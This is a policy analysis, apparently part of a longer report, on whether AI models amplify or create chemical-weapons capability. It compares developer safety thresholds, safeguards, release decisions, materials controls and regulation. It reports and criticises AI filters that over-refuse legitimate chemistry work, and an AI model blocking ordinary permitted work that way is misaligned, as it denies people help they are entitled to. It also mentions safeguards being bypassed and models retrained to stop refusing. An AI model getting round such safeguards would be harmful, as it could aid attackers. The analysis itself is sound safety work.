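Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes the distinction most explicitly, with one threshold for "non-novel" chemical or biological weapons and another for "novel" ones. A model reaches the non-novel threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It reaches the novel threshold if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. This second threshold is meant for a team that has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

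The non-novel threshold concerns abilities that are new to a person. The novel threshold requires both a weapon new to the world and a team that could not have developed it without the model or a rare expert. A model that only helped such experts work faster would not cross the novel threshold, even though the weapon they produced could be just as new.

Four other large developers have published comparable rules. OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework, and Meta calls its own the Frontier AI Framework. Amazon has a Frontier Model Safety Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic introduced five versions between February and July 2026), so the older versions in the table may differ from what the other companies apply to their newest models.

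| Developer and version | Whose ability must rise | Baseline | Place of chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical training (known weapons); well-resourced teams (new weapons) | For new weapons, a world with only the best AI of 2023 | Shares both thresholds with biology |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant background (known threats); experts (new threats) | For known threats, the tools of 2021 | Shares a category with biology |
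| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Harm expected without the model, with no fixed year | One of four CBRN fields |
| Meta, February 2025 | People with low or moderate skill; highly skilled people for the gravest biological threats | Existing tools without generative AI | Shares only the lower level with biology |
| Amazon, February 2025 | People who are not experts in the subject | Public research and tools | One of four CBRN fields |

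None of the five has a separate threshold for chemistry. A model can therefore reach a "chemical and biological" threshold because of its biological capabilities alone, and readers would learn little about its chemical capabilities from the announcement. Companies could easily report the two fields separately, as Gupta and colleagues did for Amazon's model.

The highest levels are also written with pathogens in mind. Anthropic specifies that a novel weapon must be capable of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Countries have reported more than seven million deaths from COVID-19, while START has recorded 546 deaths from all CBRN attacks by violent non-state actors in 35 years. A chemical agent does not spread from person to person, so hardly any chemical weapon could meet this standard, however new. OpenAI's example of a new threat at its highest level is a biological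 agent, and Meta's higher levels cover only biological weapons.

This is a defensible way to rank catastrophes, but a new chemical agent that hospitals and detectors did not recognise could kill five hundred people and easily fall below the top level of all three frameworks. It would also fit poorly into the lower levels at Anthropic and OpenAI, which concern known weapons.

Meta's framework comes closest to defining "new". It covers only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that could not be achieved with existing tools at that scale, by that kind of actor or at that cost. A familiar poison could therefore count if a new group of people became able to use it, though in the chemistry review's terms that would be amplification.

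Anthropic and OpenAI compare some abilities with a baseline of what was available in a fixed year, so that many small increases don't add up unnoticed from one release to the next. But almost every model will eventually exceed a fixed baseline, including models that add nothing to what others already offer. A developer needs the fixed baseline to judge how far the total risk has risen, and a comparison with what is available now to judge whether holding back a particular model would help.

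### Safeguards on the newest models

Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections on models that reach either threshold. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways past the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists these among the measures Anthropic commits to regardless of what its competitors do. For the novel threshold, Anthropic would extend the protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on early detection and response. This plan for limiting models therefore relies partly on defences outside them.

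Anthropic decided in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross the novel threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. It still restricted some biology research on the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that most of this decision rests on exercises in which people probed the model. Chemistry had no automated results to check the judgement against.

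The margin may be small. In its assessment of the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic said the same judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If so, much depends on the safeguards working.

Anthropic's newest release, on 9 November 2026, is again one model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. Since July 2025, OpenAI has also treated leading models as "High" risk in its joint biological and chemical category, as a precaution, and has added safeguards against both kinds of misuse.

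Safeguards can fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Testing the classifiers would not have revealed this gap.

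On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep pace with development. Such a pause covers all the risks at once, so it does not depend on whether the chemical risks are new.

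### What official warnings rest on

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned from a large group of independent experts, gives the best-documented official judgement. It finds that models can provide laboratory instructions and help with troubleshooting. It also says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Tests can fail to rule this out because the results are alarming or because the tests are too weak to settle the matter, so the companies' reason is evidence about the limits of their tests as well as about the models.

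The US intelligence community judges in its 2026 threat assessment, cited in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those states are best placed to turn an AI prediction into a new agent, but the existence of their programmes is not evidence that AI has helped them.

On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned at the Doha Forum in Qatar that AI could speed up the development of chemical weapons (Corbett, 2026, *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI*). That would amplify an existing risk, but EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons* (2026) also describes a concern about who might develop such weapons. Metreweli said MI6 was examining how states and rogue actors use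 and abuse AI, and she asked developers to allow outside testing. EconoTimes mentions no specific case. Metreweli may well know of cases she cannot discuss, so her warning deserves some weight, but nobody outside MI6 can judge how much.

Anthropic filed papers for a planned sale of shares with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the company's warning in those papers that its most capable models had shown capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. Anthropic added that its safeguards are imperfect and that people have got past them.

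"Have shown" is stronger than the usual claims about what future models might do. But the sentence covers several kinds of weapon, so it could be true even if it held only for biological weapons. Meaningful assistance is also a lower bar than significant help with a catastrophic weapon, so the filing doesn't contradict the company's view that it is hard to be sure whether its models cross the non-novel threshold.

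A share prospectus is also an odd source for a balanced estimate, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. But a company has little reason to tell investors that its product already has a dangerous ability unless it believes this. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, still carries the standard notice that the prospectus is incomplete and may change.

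### The case for controlling materials and preparing for attacks

If AI mainly amplifies existing dangers, the natural response is to strengthen existing defences. A supplier who checks customers can stop a suspicious buyer whether the buyer learned chemistry from a chatbot, a textbook or a university. Detectors, antidotes and trained emergency crews also help regardless of where an attacker learned chemistry, and they are useful after industrial accidents too. Governments can justify this spending without first settling how much AI adds to the risk.

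Checks on buyers are weak for common industrial chemicals and for insiders, so in these cases a government has to rely more on site security and on treating victims quickly.

Some of this work is losing funding. Koblentz reported in October 2026 that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, and that its support for the OPCW was also at risk. Much of the work remains to be done in Syria, where the government that replaced Assad is still cleaning up what his chemical programme left behind. Old stocks are dangerous regardless of AI, because anyone who finds a usable weapon can skip the stages of acquiring materials and producing it.

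The cuts also come at an awkward time for the OPCW. According to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, the organisation finished overseeing the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023 and has since shifted its focus to preventing chemical weapons from re-emerging. Unlike destroying a countable stockpile, prevention has no end point, so it needs steady funding and is harder to defend in a budget.

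An earlier Lawfare article reported that the Pentagon had told agencies that deter biological and chemical threats to assess cuts in staff and funding, from 25% up to closing programmes entirely. The instruction only required an assessment, but together with the 2023 lapse of the US programme for securing chemical sites, it suggests that the government has been giving chemical security less priority while AI may be making it more important.

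### The case for limiting models

If AI enables many more people to make a weapon, defences outside the model have to handle more attempts. A supplier can closely examine a handful of odd orders but not hundreds. Limits on models act earlier, while someone is still learning and planning in private and a supplier or the police may have nothing to notice yet. The company that runs the model can also see a series of questions that each look harmless alone.

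Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. That is right about help from the developer's own service, but the safeguards don't restrict access to materials or to help from other models. An attacker will look for the least protected model that is good enough, so strict limits at one company may do little if a similar model elsewhere has none.

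### Do the two approaches conflict?

The invented numbers from the worked example in the opening section can show how the two approaches interact. In that example, an attacker with a model's help had a 0.9% chance of success. Suppose a government halves the chance of getting materials, from 0.2 to 0.1. Suppose also that limits on models prevent 60% of would-be attackers from getting help, while the other 40% get past the limits or find another model. The table gives the average chance of success for attackers who would have had a 0.5% chance without AI, and for beginners who would have had a 0.05% chance.

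| Measures in place | Attackers starting at 0.5% | Beginners starting at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Materials controls | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Limits on models | 0.66% | 0.39% |
| Both | 0.33% | 0.20% |

Controlling materials does more than limiting models to stop the more able attackers, but limiting models does slightly more to stop beginners, because almost all of their ability came from the model. The distinction between amplifying an ability and creating one therefore affects which measure does more, but each measure helps against both groups, and using both is always best.

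The result depends heavily on the two assumed effects. If the limits stopped only 30% of beginners from getting help, the average chance for beginners would be about 0.65%, and materials controls would do more for both groups. The table also leaves out attackers who never use AI, whom limits on models cannot affect.

More AI-assisted attackers would make materials controls more valuable, because there would be more attempts that suppliers might stop. People who think AI creates new abilities therefore have more reason to want good controls on chemicals. Those who think it only amplifies old dangers may still want limits on models if the amplification is large and the limits impose little burden.

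The two approaches also have separate budgets. Developers pay for classifiers, while governments pay for inspectors and emergency crews. But the approaches compete for political attention and for the few people who understand chemical weapons, and this competition is the strongest part of Arnold and Mauroni's complaint about speculative scenarios. A legislature would be making a mistake if it passed an AI law and then considered chemical security dealt with, particularly if it was cutting inspections in the same year.

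The distinction matters more if AI produces new chemical weapons. Checks based on lists of named chemicals would then work less well, and it would be worth funding detectors that can flag unfamiliar substances and preparing hospitals to treat people by their symptoms before anyone has identified the agent. Access to automated laboratories would also need closer checks, because AI predictions about new chemicals are of little use to someone who can't test them.

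### Published weights

Waiting to publish a model's weights has some value even when the expected danger is low, because a developer can publish them later but can never recall them.

Withholding a model adds little protection if an equally capable open model already exists. If the model would be the first of its kind, withholding it delays the danger until another developer publishes an equivalent. A year's delay could give suppliers and emergency services time to prepare, but a two-week delay would mostly inconvenience researchers.

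Publishing a model's weights lets chemists run it on confidential data without sending the data to another company, adapt it to their own field, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. In 2024, NTIA recommended that the US government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them for the time being. That was reasonable given the weak evidence of uplift from 2024 models, but NTIA explicitly based its recommendation on the evidence at the time.

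Releasing a model in stages is a sensible middle course. The developer offers the model through its own service first, tests it without safeguards, watches for misuse, and releases the weights once it has reason to think the added risk is small. The tests need to include versions retrained to stop refusing, since an attacker would use one. For chemistry, they should include planning and troubleshooting tasks as well as multiple-choice questions.

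Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training is more durable than teaching it to refuse, though someone could still add the knowledge later. Campbell and colleagues propose a related method for specialised models. They add noise to the sensitive parts of a chemical dataset, so that models trained on it make poor predictions about those compounds but remain useful for others. This suits a model that predicts toxicity, but it is harder to apply to a language model, whose knowledge of ordinary chemistry overlaps heavily with what an attacker would need.

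### The cost to legitimate chemists

Almost everyone who asks a model about toxic chemicals has a good reason. Toxicologists, firefighters, drug developers and chemical plant operators need to know what a substance does and what could go wrong with it. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter applied only to the early questions in that project might have flagged them as work on a poison.

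Because attackers are rare, even a small error rate can affect many legitimate users. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model receives a million chemistry questions a day, ten of them from people planning harm. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would turn away about 10,000 legitimate questions, or roughly 1,100 for each dangerous one it catches. Cutting the wrongful blocks by 85% would reduce that to about 170, if the filter still caught the same nine.

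Anthropic made a change of about this size in biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept its restrictions on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests the earlier filter had been blocking a lot of ordinary work. Of the remaining restrictions, chemists are most likely to run into those on toxicology.

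Too many refusals can also make safety worse. A chemist who can't get an answer about a hazardous reaction may go ahead without one or switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Refusals can also slow the development of antidotes and detectors, which the argument for materials controls and emergency response depends on. But the most dangerous questions are probably a small part of what chemists ask, so a well-aimed filter need not hinder them much.

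Letting verified users past the filters is a reasonable compromise, and it resembles the licences that governments already require for some chemicals. But it favours people at established institutions. Anthropic offers its verification programmes to organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity, which doesn't suit a student or a small firm making pesticides or coatings. Verification is also weak against insiders, who have been involved fairly often in criminal chemical cases and would pass most checks.

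### Regulating a narrow class of models

Alampara and colleagues propose that governments regulate only a narrow class of advanced chemical models. Most chemists use models for harmless work, and a rule that covered all of them would burden thousands of laboratories to constrain a handful of dangerous systems. A narrow rule would also let regulators concentrate their limited expertise where a mistake could do the most harm.

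The proposal makes sense if the concern is new kinds of weapons, since advanced chemical models are the ones most likely to help a skilled team find an unfamiliar toxic compound. It does much less about novices, who would get more help from an ordinary chatbot that explains, plans and troubleshoots than from a powerful model that predicts molecular properties. A law limited to chemical models could miss the kind of help that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their lower thresholds to address.

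Deciding which models belong in the class would also be difficult. A law based on a model's training data or stated purpose would miss a general-purpose model that operates specialised chemistry software. One based on computing power would cover large models but miss small ones like MegaSyn, the program from the 2021 exercise. Testing what the whole system can do, including its tools, would be fairer, but regulators would need good chemical evaluations, which hardly exist yet.

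Legislators could require a licence for only the most capable chemical systems and place a lighter duty on developers of leading general-purpose models, who would have to test for chemical uplift and publish the results separately from those for biology. This wouldn't affect most academic models. Legislators would still have to decide who counts as a leading developer, and any exemption for small laboratories would have to be narrow enough that a company couldn't use it to release a dangerous system through a university partner.
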